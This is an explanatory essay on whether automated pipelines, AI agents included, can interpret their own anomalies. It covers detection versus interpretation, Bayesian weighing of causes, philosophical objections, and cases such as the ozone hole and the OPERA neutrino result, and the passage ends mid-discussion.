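# Human oversight of AI-assisted pipelines: whether automation can determine what its own anomalies mean

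## What is an anomaly, and how does detecting one differ from interpreting it?

An automated pipeline is a chain of steps that turns raw data into results or decisions without a person handling each item. Banks use pipelines to process card payments, observatories to process images of the sky, and weather services to process thermometer readings. Many pipelines include a step that looks for anomalies, which are observations that differ from what a stated model of normal behaviour predicts. This step can flag a payment, a point of light or a temperature as unusual, but the pipeline may not be able to work out why the item is unusual or what to do about it. In high-stakes work, people usually do that part.

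The H.J. Andrews Experimental Forest, a research site in the mountains of Oregon, had a simple pipeline of this kind. *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams* (Dereszynski and Dietterich, 2012) describes twelve air-temperature sensors there, on towers at three weather stations. Each sensor took a reading every 15 minutes. A data logger collected the readings and sent them to headquarters, where an expert checked them for errors before publication. Checking by hand typically delayed such data by three to six months, which was a good reason to automate it.

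### Anomalous relative to a model

To say that a reading departs from normal, one needs an account of normal. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, write that account as a probability density p⁺(x), which describes how thickly normal observations cluster around each possible value x. The anomalies are the values where the density is at or below some cut-off τ:

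A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

In most applications nobody knows p⁺, so engineers estimate it from past data that they assume to be mostly normal. A detector then usually returns an anomaly score, often s(x) = −log p(x), which rises as the estimated density falls. The score ranks observations from most ordinary to oddest. It is not in general the probability that something is wrong, because the formula has no term for faults, fraud or discoveries.

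A reading sets off an alarm when its anomaly score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The number of false alarms also grows with the volume of data. One Andrews sensor produces 35,040 readings a year. If one normal reading in 10,000 crosses the threshold, twelve sensors will set off about 42 false alarms a year even when every instrument is working properly.

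The same value can be anomalous under one model and ordinary under another. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. A detector that ignores such context can miss serious faults. At Andrews, snow once buried the lowest sensor on a tower, and the sensor then reported a nearly constant −2 °C for about three weeks. Because −2 °C is an ordinary winter temperature, only a model that includes the daily rise and fall of air temperature would flag the readings as anomalous.

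Swapped cables are even harder to detect. Two neighbouring sensors on a tower differ by only a fraction of a degree, so a model of either one alone can't detect the swap. A joint model of all four sensors might, because the top one should be the warmest in mid-afternoon and the coolest in the middle of the night.

"Anomalous" therefore describes a relation between an observation and a model, and somebody has to choose the model. This is difficult in the sciences. As Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*, looking for departures from known behaviour first requires codifying that behaviour completely.

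### Four tasks

Dealing with an anomaly involves four tasks, each with its own standard of success.

| Task | What it settles | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether an observation is anomalous | Few missed anomalies, few false alarms, little delay |
| Attribution | Which inputs, components or steps the anomaly came from | The true source is at or near the top of the list of suspects |
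| Interpretation | What caused the anomaly and what it implies for the purpose at hand | The stated cause is right, the evidence supports it, and the stated confidence is deserved |
| Decision | What to do about it | The action puts things right without doing new harm |

The people who keep large online services running use a similar division. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the software that helps them and lists six stages: detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Localizing is attribution, diagnosing is interpretation, and mitigating puts a decision into effect. Triage sorts alerts and sends them to whoever is responsible, and learning turns a finished incident into a new test or monitor.

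Zhao and colleagues warn that a system may do well at one stage and still pass unsuitable material to the next. In their example, a software release gradually fills a server's memory. Restarting the server can shorten response times for a while, which looks like success, but the fault remains until someone withdraws the release.

Detection and interpretation are easily confused, partly because of how people define the terms. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) includes a classic definition of an outlier as something that deviates so much "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". A detector can measure the deviation, but the suspicion is already a first guess about the cause. According to Gangler, Ishida and colleagues in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025), astronomy researchers often have to analyse the data themselves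 to find out why software flagged an event.

Attribution comes closer to interpretation than detection does but still falls short of it, as a test on New York taxi records illustrates. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method that uses a map of which quantities influence which others to identify the variable where an anomaly began. It also sorts anomalies into measurement errors, where the event was normal but the record is wrong, and mechanism changes, where the process itself was different. In a sample of 5,000 trips, the method found one with a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, although the pick-up and drop-off points almost coincided and the ride lasted a fraction of a minute. The taxi would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound, so a measurement error is the sensible explanation.

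The mechanism changes included two trips with a fare of $52, the official flat fare for Kennedy airport. Another trip had a fare of $220 for a ride that lasted under a minute and covered no distance, which looked like possible fraud. All three classifications were correct by the method's own definitions, since something other than the usual meter had set the price. A regulator would still need to distinguish a flat fare from fraud. For the airport trips, that took metadata about the rate, which was not part of the distances, times and fares that the method had analysed.

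### One low reading, four meanings

Suppose a mountain station reports 5 °C at six o'clock on an April evening and −15 °C an hour later. Detecting the anomaly is easy because a drop that large is far outside the pattern of past April evenings. Attributing it is not much harder, because temperature accounts for nearly all of the anomaly score among the values the station sends. Interpreting it means considering at least four possible explanations.

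The sensor may have failed. Some failures leave a code in the data, such as the −53.3 that the loggers at Andrews recorded when a sensor came loose and the −6999 they recorded when the voltage went out of range, but a half-broken wire leaves no such code. If the sensor has failed, the technician should discard the reading and replace the part.

The sensor may be fine and the software at fault. If an update makes the pipeline treat a Celsius reading as Fahrenheit and convert it again, 5 °C becomes (5 − 32) × 5/9 = −15 °C. Replacing the sensor would not fix this. Someone has to correct the code and recompute every reading since the update at every station that shares the code, including those whose wrong values were too plausible to trigger an alarm.

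The air may really have turned that cold, because of a sharp cold front of a kind that meteorologists know well but seldom see at the site. If so, nothing needs repair, the reading should stay in the record, and nearby fruit growers need a frost warning.

Another possibility is that the air turned cold through a process nobody has described. In that case the reading may be the most valuable of the year, and the right response is to take more measurements and eventually change the model of normal behaviour.

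The anomaly score is the same in all four cases because the number being scored is the same. How likely each explanation is depends on other facts, such as how often sensors fail and how often sharp fronts arrive.

Mistakes in interpreting an anomaly can be serious, and one of the easiest to make is discarding a true reading. An automatic station in Greenland recorded −69.6 °C on 22 December 1991. The World Meteorological Organization did not recognise this as the lowest temperature ever recorded in the Northern Hemisphere until September 2020, after a committee had examined the instrument's calibration, how the station was monitored and the weather over the region (WMO, 2020). The committee's work gave grounds for believing a reading that had not changed in nearly 29 years.

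Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, measured how often automatic rules mistake real events for sensor faults. They placed soil and temperature sensors around three turtle nests in a Maryland wetland and used a weather station about 700 metres away to record when it rained. Common fault-detection rules marked up to 45% of the readings taken during rain as faults. For soil moisture, many of these errors fell in the first half hour of rain, when the moisture jumps and the data are most interesting. When the researchers loosened the rules enough to accept the rain readings, the rules missed most of the artificial faults added to the data as a test. The rules could detect unusual readings, but their interpretation of those readings as faults was fixed in advance.

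### Rare events and wrong models

A known rare event and a new phenomenon can produce the same reading, but they have different consequences for the model. If a model of April evenings predicts a fall of 20 degrees in an hour once in fifty years, then one such evening in fifty years fits the model. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, stresses that a rare event occurring at its predicted rate counts as a success for the model. Its example is the gravitational waves from merging black holes, which are rare and turn up about as often as theory predicts.

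But if such evenings were independent, the model would give three in a single year a probability of little more than one in a million. Cold evenings tend to cluster, so a careful analyst would allow for that first, and then suspect either the instruments or the model.

Physicists and statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues write this as P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, where P* is the real process and the set contains every version of the model that the parameters θ allow. A temperature model with one fixed average for each day of the year is misspecified for a warming climate, because no choice of averages can produce a trend. The signs of misspecification are events that occur at the wrong rate, have unexpected properties, or appear where the model allows none.

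An outlier, by contrast, is a single observation, and its existence alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Fitting all the available data doesn't prove that a model is correctly specified either, since it may arrive at the right numbers through the wrong process.

Ruff and colleagues illustrate a related distinction with cats. If the model of normality covers cats, a dog comes from a different process, a LaPerm is a rare but genuine cat, and a newly bred variety means that the model needs updating. Some researchers call these three cases anomalies, outliers and novelties respectively. Ruff and colleagues call them all anomalies, because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. That is reasonable for detection, but anyone who has to act on an alarm will want to know which of the three cases raised it.

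### Outliers that matter to nobody

Many outliers are real but unimportant. Sales jump at Christmas, for example, and shops already know why. Ding, Seleznev and colleagues (2023) worked with fraud analysts at the American bank Capital One. Their paper, *From Explanation to Action*, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between statistical oddity and practical relevance. *ReForest* (2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old employee earning $100,000, who is unusual in the personnel file but ordinary for a senior developer in an expensive region.

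Whether an anomaly matters depends on what the data are used for. A hard frost in April can ruin an orchard but will hardly affect a ski resort, though the anomaly score is the same for both. Interpreting an anomaly therefore includes working out what it implies as well as what caused it. In Ding and colleagues' system, software groups suspicious transactions and proposes a rule for catching similar ones, but an analyst first decides whether the group is really fraud and can rewrite the rule.

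Another response is to stop defining anomalies by rarity. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI systems understand odd photographs, defines an anomaly as something that breaks an established expectation. The systems must describe what is odd, explain why it is odd, and give a plausible account of how it came about. A system can explain well why something is odd without identifying its cause.

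People who design anomaly-detection tests face the same difficulty when they need an answer key. Campolongo and colleagues ran a competition in which software had to find hybrid butterflies using only photographs. The competition could measure detection because the organizers had already used DNA to identify the hybrids.

### The main question

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database search and reading the results before choosing the next step. With access to the right records, an agent could look up the mountain station's last software update and find the double conversion, which no score computed from the temperatures alone would reveal.

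Whether automation can determine what its own anomalies mean is therefore an open question. It can mean either whether any automated system could do this or whether present systems do. "Its own anomalies" include faults in the pipeline as well as oddities in the data, because the unit error in the software looks the same as weather to someone who sees only the output.

Any system that tries to determine what an anomaly means faces at least one firm limit. Suhr and colleagues show that a measurement error and a real change can have identical observable effects when no other measured quantity depends on the one in question. If both also produce the same spread of values, even infinite data of the same sort will not separate them. A lone thermometer has this problem when nothing else nearby responds to the cold, unless its failures produce a recognizable value such as −53.3. The limit also applies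 to a person with the same data. A technician can overcome it by taking a second thermometer to the tower, and a machine could do so by ordering a second measurement. Interpreting an anomaly therefore depends largely on what evidence a system can obtain and on who decides what the result is for.

Only testing can show whether present systems can interpret anomalies, and the answer may change from year to year. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to run online services, in a literature search that ended in August 2026. In the published evaluations, fourteen gave advice for a person to act on, six investigated without being able to change anything, and two could alter the service within narrow limits. These figures describe how much authority the systems had under test, not how often they were right. In physics, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues expect automated systems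 to be useful soon for generating possible explanations in bulk. They write that the same system can supply a hundred plausible explanations for one anomaly, but a human researcher still has to pick out the interesting ones.

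## Why does a detector's alarm not reveal its cause?

A detector flags the mountain station's reading of −15 °C because the reading is very improbable under its model of ordinary April evenings. That model does not contain the facts needed to choose between the possible causes.

### Weighing the causes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, specifies which facts. For a possible cause C and a reading x,

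P(C | x) = P(C) × P(x | C) ÷ (the sum of P(C′) × P(x | C′) over every cause C′ on the list)

The prior, P(C), is how common the cause is before anyone sees the reading. The likelihood, P(x | C), is how often that cause produces such a reading when it is present. Multiplying the two gives the cause's weight, and dividing that weight by the total for all possible causes gives the cause's probability given the reading.

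As an invented example, suppose the station's sensor is faulty in one hour out of 10,000, and a faulty sensor gives a reading near −15 °C one time in ten. The weight of a fault is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that sharp cold fronts arrive in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in eleven years, and half of them bring such a reading. The weight of a real event is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining possibility is that the sensor works, the evening is ordinary, and random scatter in the measurement gives −15 °C by chance. Nearly every hour is ordinary, so the prior is close to 1, and if scatter produces this reading one time in a million, the weight is about 10⁻⁶.

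The total is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A fault therefore has a probability of 62.5%, a real event 31.25% and chance 6.25%.

The detector has only one of these numbers, the one in a million. If the station's owners fit a sensor that fails a tenth as often, the weight of a fault drops to 10⁻⁶ and a real event becomes the most likely explanation at 71%, but the anomaly score does not change. A very low probability under the normal model does not even rule out chance. If faults and cold fronts were both a thousand times rarer, chance would hold more than 98% of the total weight, because the other explanations would be even less probable.

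### A second thermometer

Suppose a thermometer in the next valley shows the same plunge. A cold front that hits one valley reaches the other about half the time, so the probability of agreement given a real event is 0.5. If the fault is a broken wire, the second sensor would have to break in the same way in the same hour, and 0.001 is a generous estimate of that probability. Multiplying each weight by its new likelihood gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a real event and 10⁻⁸ for a fault. Scatter would have to affect both sensors independently, which is too rare to change the result. The probability of a real event rises to about 99.6%.

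The conclusion reverses if the fault is in software that both stations use, such as the double unit conversion. Both readings are then wrong together and certain to agree, so the fault's weight stays at 10⁻⁵ and the probability of a fault rises to 80%.

| Cause | Weight after one reading | Probability after one reading | After agreement, if a fault affects one sensor | After agreement, if a fault affects shared software |
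|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 10⁻⁵ | 62.5% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Real event | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 31.25% | 99.6% | 20% |
| Chance | 10⁻⁶ | 6.25% | about 0 | about 0 |

Most networks have both independent and shared faults. If shared software accounts for only a tenth of the probability of a fault, then when the thermometers agree, the probability of a real event is 71%, and the shared fault accounts for nearly all of the other 29%. The value of a second source depends on whether it can fail independently of the first. The same problem arises when one AI model checks the work of another that makes the same mistakes.

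### Causes missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, so their shares add up to 100% even when the true cause is not listed. Suppose the engineers thought of broken sensors, cold fronts and chance, but not of an error in the shared code. When the second thermometer agrees, their system will report a real event with 99.6% confidence. If the list had also included a shared software fault with a weight of 10⁻⁵, the same two readings would have given a real event a probability of about 20%, although the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

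Adding "something else" to the list of possible causes helps only a little. An engineer can guess its prior probability, but Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the thermometer readings given that cause, which the engineer can't calculate for an unspecified cause.

Philosophers have argued about a close relative of this problem since 1989. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Bas van Fraassen objected that all the available hypotheses may be false, in which case the winner is merely the best of a bad lot. Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that some cheese has gone. They can think of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination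 combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very unlikely, and they have not thought of a mouse. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, states the premise that the inference needs, which is that no explanation people have overlooked is as good as the best one they have.

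Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, tried to avoid the problem by comparing a hypothesis with its negation, because together they cover every possibility. Dellsén objects that this comparison would favour almost any explanation over its negation. For example, "someone broke in" explains a forced lock and missing valuables, but "nobody broke in" explains nothing. The entry for "something else" is weak for the same reason.

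Jonah Schupbach complains that the objection blames the method for its premises, since any form of reasoning can go wrong when it starts from bad ones. But in the mouse case the premises are true. The cheese is gone, and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered. As Dellsén points out, the method has led from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which is a fair criticism of it.

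Davey (2024) gives a more useful reply in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*. Davey would allow the inference only to someone with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, including those they would think of if calmer or could learn by asking a nearby expert. A person who finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames one roommate, without ever thinking of the other, has not met that condition. The standard is demanding but practical for the mountain station. The record of software updates is easily available, so a system that never consults it should not report 99.6%. Davey's rule also means that people can make the inference only late in an inquiry, once they know the subject well, but the first alarm from a new instrument comes early.

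*Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (Iranzo 2001) rejects the assumption behind the dispute and argues that we can be justified in believing an explanation without comparing it with rivals. That is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian calculation, in which every new rival with nonzero probability takes probability away from the others.

*Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (2021) points out that the objection has to assume the truth is always more likely to lie outside the list than on it. In an established pipeline, engineers can measure how often the true cause is missing from the list. If they have traced 1,000 past alarms to their causes, and 50 of those causes were not on the list at the time, the list misses about 5% of causes. The 99.6% should then come down to about 95%, or lower if the cause has been missing more often for alarms of this kind.

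Fundamental science has no such record. Its closest equivalent is the history of past theories, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford uses to argue that scientists repeatedly fail to conceive of serious alternatives. He summarises the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's, and at each stage the evidence of the time also supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined. Today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Philip Kitcher and many other philosophers answer that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a good theory, and that anyone who doubts the theory should produce the rival. Stanford concedes that the historical evidence is fallible.

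Most unanticipated causes of pipeline anomalies are less exotic. The engineers' list omits a double unit conversion, for example, but thousands of programmers could have suggested it. Stanford's argument applies fully only to the fourth explanation of the mountain reading, a process that nobody has described. A longer list, more records and more people to ask will help a great deal in identifying the others.

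### Which assumption failed?

A surprising reading also contradicts several beliefs at once. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", as Duhem wrote of the experiment.

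For the mountain station the group includes the weather model (W), a working sensor (S), a data logger that passes readings on unchanged (L) and correct conversion code (C). Together they predict a reading in the normal range (N):

If W and S and L and C, then N.
Not N.
Therefore not (W and S and L and C).

Gillies (1993), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes the same pattern for a theory of planetary motion and adds that finding which premise is false is often a serious problem in real research. In the weather case, the prediction is only highly probable, so it could also have failed by chance.

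When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the discrepancy. Astronomers could not have told from the two discrepancies alone that one was due to a missing planet and the other to a failure of Newton's theory.

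A further prediction separated the two cases. Soudin (2025), in *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective*, sets out the steps as the philosopher Hilary Putnam described them. Astronomers keep the law of gravitation and the known planets, assume exactly one more planet, and calculate its orbit, which they can then check with a telescope. A proposed sensor fault at the mountain station needs the same kind of test. If the wire is broken, its electrical resistance should also be wrong.

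Quine went further than Duhem and held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, blames such arguments for much of the doubt about whether science has a dependable method. Laudan replies that what is logically possible is not always reasonable. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could keep the belief by concluding that they are hallucinating, but that would ordinarily be a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Quine counted the rules of good reasoning among the beliefs open to revision.

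That last dispute matters little to someone maintaining thermometers, who can already use Bayes' rule to rank the possible causes from records of how often wires break, loggers corrupt data and programmers make mistakes with units. Duhem's point still holds for the alarm, because the alarm doesn't include those records.

### Different mechanisms, same data

Even a lot of data can fit several causes equally well. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may choose the games, or something else, such as being bullied, may lead to both. All three would produce the same correlation.

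Two systems with opposite causes can produce identical data. Let X be the load on a database and Y the delay on a website, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In one system, load causes delay, with Y = 0.8X plus random noise. In the other, slow pages make users click again, so delay causes load, with X = 0.8Y plus noise. If the quantities are normally distributed and the noise has a variance of 0.36 in both systems, X and Y have exactly the same joint distribution in each, so no amount of passive recording will tell the systems apart.

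An experiment will distinguish the two systems. If an engineer forces the load up to X = 2, the delay rises to 1.6 on average in the first system and stays at its usual average of zero in the second. Intervening works because it cuts the link from the delay back to the load. Similarly, one more measurement can expose the measurement error Suhr and colleagues describe, which looks just like a real change.

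Whether two explanations are equivalent can therefore depend on the equipment available. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that new instruments and background knowledge can separate theories that once seemed indistinguishable. A few equivalences look permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so if that physics is right, no observation could settle which is true. Pipeline faults are rarely like that, because someone can usually inspect the pipeline's inner workings.

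### The same data in a different encoding

The objections so far concern what caused an odd reading. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, for detectors that flag readings with low probability density, even which readings count as odd can depend on how someone chose to represent the data. This holds even when the detector uses the exact true density.

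Suppose a workshop makes cubes with edges of up to 1 cm, and larger cubes are more common, so that the density of the edge length x is p(x) = 2x. The workshop could equally record each cube by the area of one face, x², or by its volume, x³. All three numbers carry the same information, because any one of them gives the other two. For a new number z = f(x), the density becomes

p(z) = p(x) ÷ |f′(x)|

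where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale around x. Stretching spreads the cubes out and lowers their density, and squeezing raises it.

| What the workshop records | Density for a 0.1 cm cube | Density for a 0.9 cm cube | Which looks odder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The small cube |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Volume, x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 | The large cube |

No cube has changed. Small cubes are rare, but their volumes crowd together near zero, so their density there is high.

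The middle row applies a general method. Replacing each value with the proportion of values below it gives every observation a density of 1, so a density detector cannot tell them apart. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, the observations can be re-encoded to have any chosen pattern of densities. With two or more variables, they can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while keeping the overall distribution exactly the same.

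One illustration is an image almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels. The near-black pixels are far more numerous but are spread over a thousand times as many colours, so the two groups have equal density, and a density detector flags a particular dark grey instead.

Engineers seldom choose an encoding to mislead a detector, and many changes of encoding are harmless. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, stretches the whole scale evenly and doesn't change which readings rank as most anomalous. But cameras, file formats and learned features all reshape data unevenly, in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind.

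Le Lan and Dinh discuss a remedy, which is to divide the density of normal data by the density of some alternative. Any change of encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to causes are unaffected by re-encoding for the same reason. Computing the ratio requires someone to specify how anomalies are distributed, and Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified outlier distribution. A detector therefore needs at least a rough model of the alternatives to identify anomalies reliably.

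### Tests that separate causes

A model can also be wrong without triggering an alarm. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues pointed out in August 2026 that the available tests check only whether a model reproduces the right distribution of data, not whether it has the right causal structure.

A failed test rarely shows which part is at fault. In physics the fault may lie in the theory, the description of the instrument, a numerical shortcut or an assumption about noise, and the analyst sees only that the whole chain disagrees with the data. Statistical significance does not help locate the fault. Particle physicists claim a discovery only when a deviation reaches five standard deviations, which chance would produce about three times in ten million. That threshold protects against flukes such as the apparent new particle of 2015, which reached 3.9 standard deviations and vanished when more data came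 in. It does not protect against false alarms with other causes, such as the badly connected timing system at the OPERA experiment or the galactic dust that misled BICEP2.

According to Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, people identify an anomaly's cause through the way they design tests. One method they describe is to split the data along a physically meaningful line. For example, cosmologists fit a model to light from the early universe, use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding now, and compare the prediction with direct measurements. The two disagree, and researchers are still debating whether new physics or an uncontrolled error is the reason. For the mountain station, a useful split would separate readings from before and after the latest software update, or stations that run the new code from those that do not. A random split would not help identify the cause, because both halves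 would contain the same mixture of good and bad readings.

Another method is the closure test, in which analysts feed the pipeline artificial data whose correct output they know. If an engineer enters 5 °C in place of the sensor's reading and −15 °C comes out, the fault is in the software, regardless of the actual temperature that evening. The test is limited by the quality of the artificial data, which cannot represent a process that nobody understands well enough to simulate.

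Correcting a discrepancy too early can hide a discovery. Physicists often adjust a simulation until it matches the data, which is sensible when the mismatch comes from a detector, but the same adjustment hides the mismatch when it comes from new physics.

### How far the argument reaches

These limits apply to any person or machine that has only a single reading and a model of normal behaviour. An automated system that keeps a list of possible causes, knows roughly how common they are and can run tests is much better able to identify the cause of an alarm.

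When both thermometers agree and a fault in shared software has an 80% probability, a program can run the closure test without help. If the fault would escape the test one time in a hundred, a clean result divides the odds of a fault by 100, lowering its probability from 80% to about 4% and raising that of a real event to 96%. If the test returns −15 °C instead, the program has found an error that explains both readings. The same program could read the update log first and choose the test that best separates the leading causes.

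Working this way also makes the bad lot objection much less serious. Dellsén suggests treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis to guide further investigation, not as a conclusion to believe. If every cause on the list is wrong, testing may reveal this as each one fails.

Machines may also help lengthen the list. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, propose using machine learning to search for alternatives that scientists have not conceived. Krenn and Champion (2026) describe something close to this in practice. Software has designed physics experiments that laboratories have since carried out, and one design led in 2017 to a new way of generating entanglement, a quantum link, between particles of light. People usually need weeks to work out why such a design succeeds, so an automated system can produce a working answer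 before anyone understands it.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues consider how much of the cycle of proposing, testing and revising models a language model could take over, and they identify two routes. The first is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model write candidate programs, scores each one automatically and builds new candidates from the best. It works well when the score is unambiguous, as in finding faster ways to multiply matrices. In the second, the language model proposes simulations of the process behind the data, and each simulation is weighted by how well it explains the observations. This is the Bayesian calculation again, with the language model supplying the list of causes, and its advantage is that it shows how uncertain the choice of model remains.

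They doubt that either route amounts to discovery yet, partly because nobody has a good way to score discovery. Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies, which began as an ad hoc fix for experimental results, predicted the same observations as Einstein's later derivation from simple principles, so nobody could have chosen Einstein's version on accuracy alone. They also think language models lack "taste", the sense of which adequate explanation will hold up in new conditions. This is the judgement of experienced physicists, not a measurement, and a prior can express much of what they mean by taste, such as a preference for simple explanations that fit established theory.

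*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) locates the difficulty earlier, in how the problem is set up. Programs that rediscovered scientific laws searched well, but people had already decided what to search for and supplied the basic quantities the answer needed. A diagnostic system for the mountain station has an easier task, since engineers already know what thermometers, loggers and code are. For a process nobody has described, finding the right quantities may be most of the work.

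Even in the easier case, the assumptions remain when a language model is given the list. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues observe that they move into the model's learned estimates of how plausible each explanation is and into the formula that scores each one. An engineer who doubts the figure of one sensor fault in 10,000 hours can check it against the maintenance records. If a language model ranks sensor faults higher because its training text usually gives them as the cause, the engineer has no comparable record to check.

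## How do scientists settle what an anomaly means?

In 1998 two teams of astronomers set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, and found that it was speeding up. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that the teams and many others looked for ordinary causes, such as dust, faulty calibration and a biased selection of objects, before physicists accepted the result. The result held up, and physicists now attribute the acceleration to dark energy.

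Checks like these make up most of the work of interpreting an anomaly. Of four other well-documented anomalies, one turned out to be a real change in the atmosphere, and the other three came from a loose cable, dust in our galaxy and radio interference.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

From 1957 the British Antarctic Survey measured the ozone above its base at Halley Bay. Its instrument compared sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs to different degrees. In the early years the October average was about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. By 1984 the average had fallen to about 200.

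The survey installed a newly calibrated instrument at Halley in January 1982. It recorded the same low spring ozone levels as the old one, so an ageing instrument was unlikely to explain the decline. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the finding in May 1985.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been mapping ozone since late 1978. According to Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, its software flagged values below 180 units as suspect because nobody had reliably recorded lower ones, but it didn't delete them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away as impossible. In 1984 the team noticed a surge of flags over Antarctica in the data for October 1983. They compared the readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole and doubted the satellite because the station reported about 300 units, but the station's figures turned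 out to be wrong. The team had decided that the low values were real and was preparing to present them at a conference when Farman's paper came out.

NASA later used the satellite's records to map the ozone hole back to 1979, so the measurements certainly survived. It is harder to establish how much attention the flags received before 1984, since the evidence is mainly the team's own recollection. In either account, the software detected the anomaly and the delay was in interpreting it.

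Scientists still had to explain why the ozone had fallen, and they had three main theories. Strong solar activity might have produced nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. Winds might have lifted ozone-poor air from below. Or chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, might have been destroying ozone on the surfaces of polar clouds.

Each theory predicted a different mixture of gases in the hole. Ground measurements in 1986 pointed to chlorine, and in August and September 1987 NASA flew research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. The aircraft found low levels of nitrogen oxides, which counted against the solar theory. They also found low levels of the gases that rising air would have carried up. Chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose steeply where ozone fell. The flights came a little over two years after Farman's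 paper and about four years after the readings that set off the surge of flags.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos sent through 730 km of rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was not a serious explanation. That left either new physics or an error in the distance, the clocks, the cables or the estimated departure times.

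The departure times were an obvious possible source of error. CERN made the neutrinos with pulses of protons that lasted about 10 microseconds, well over a hundred times longer than the discrepancy, so the team had to work out the timing statistically. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from them, and they still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the statistical method as the cause, but not the clock or the cables, which the new test had also used.

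Meanwhile, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, detected no such loss. That made new physics less likely but did not show what had gone wrong.

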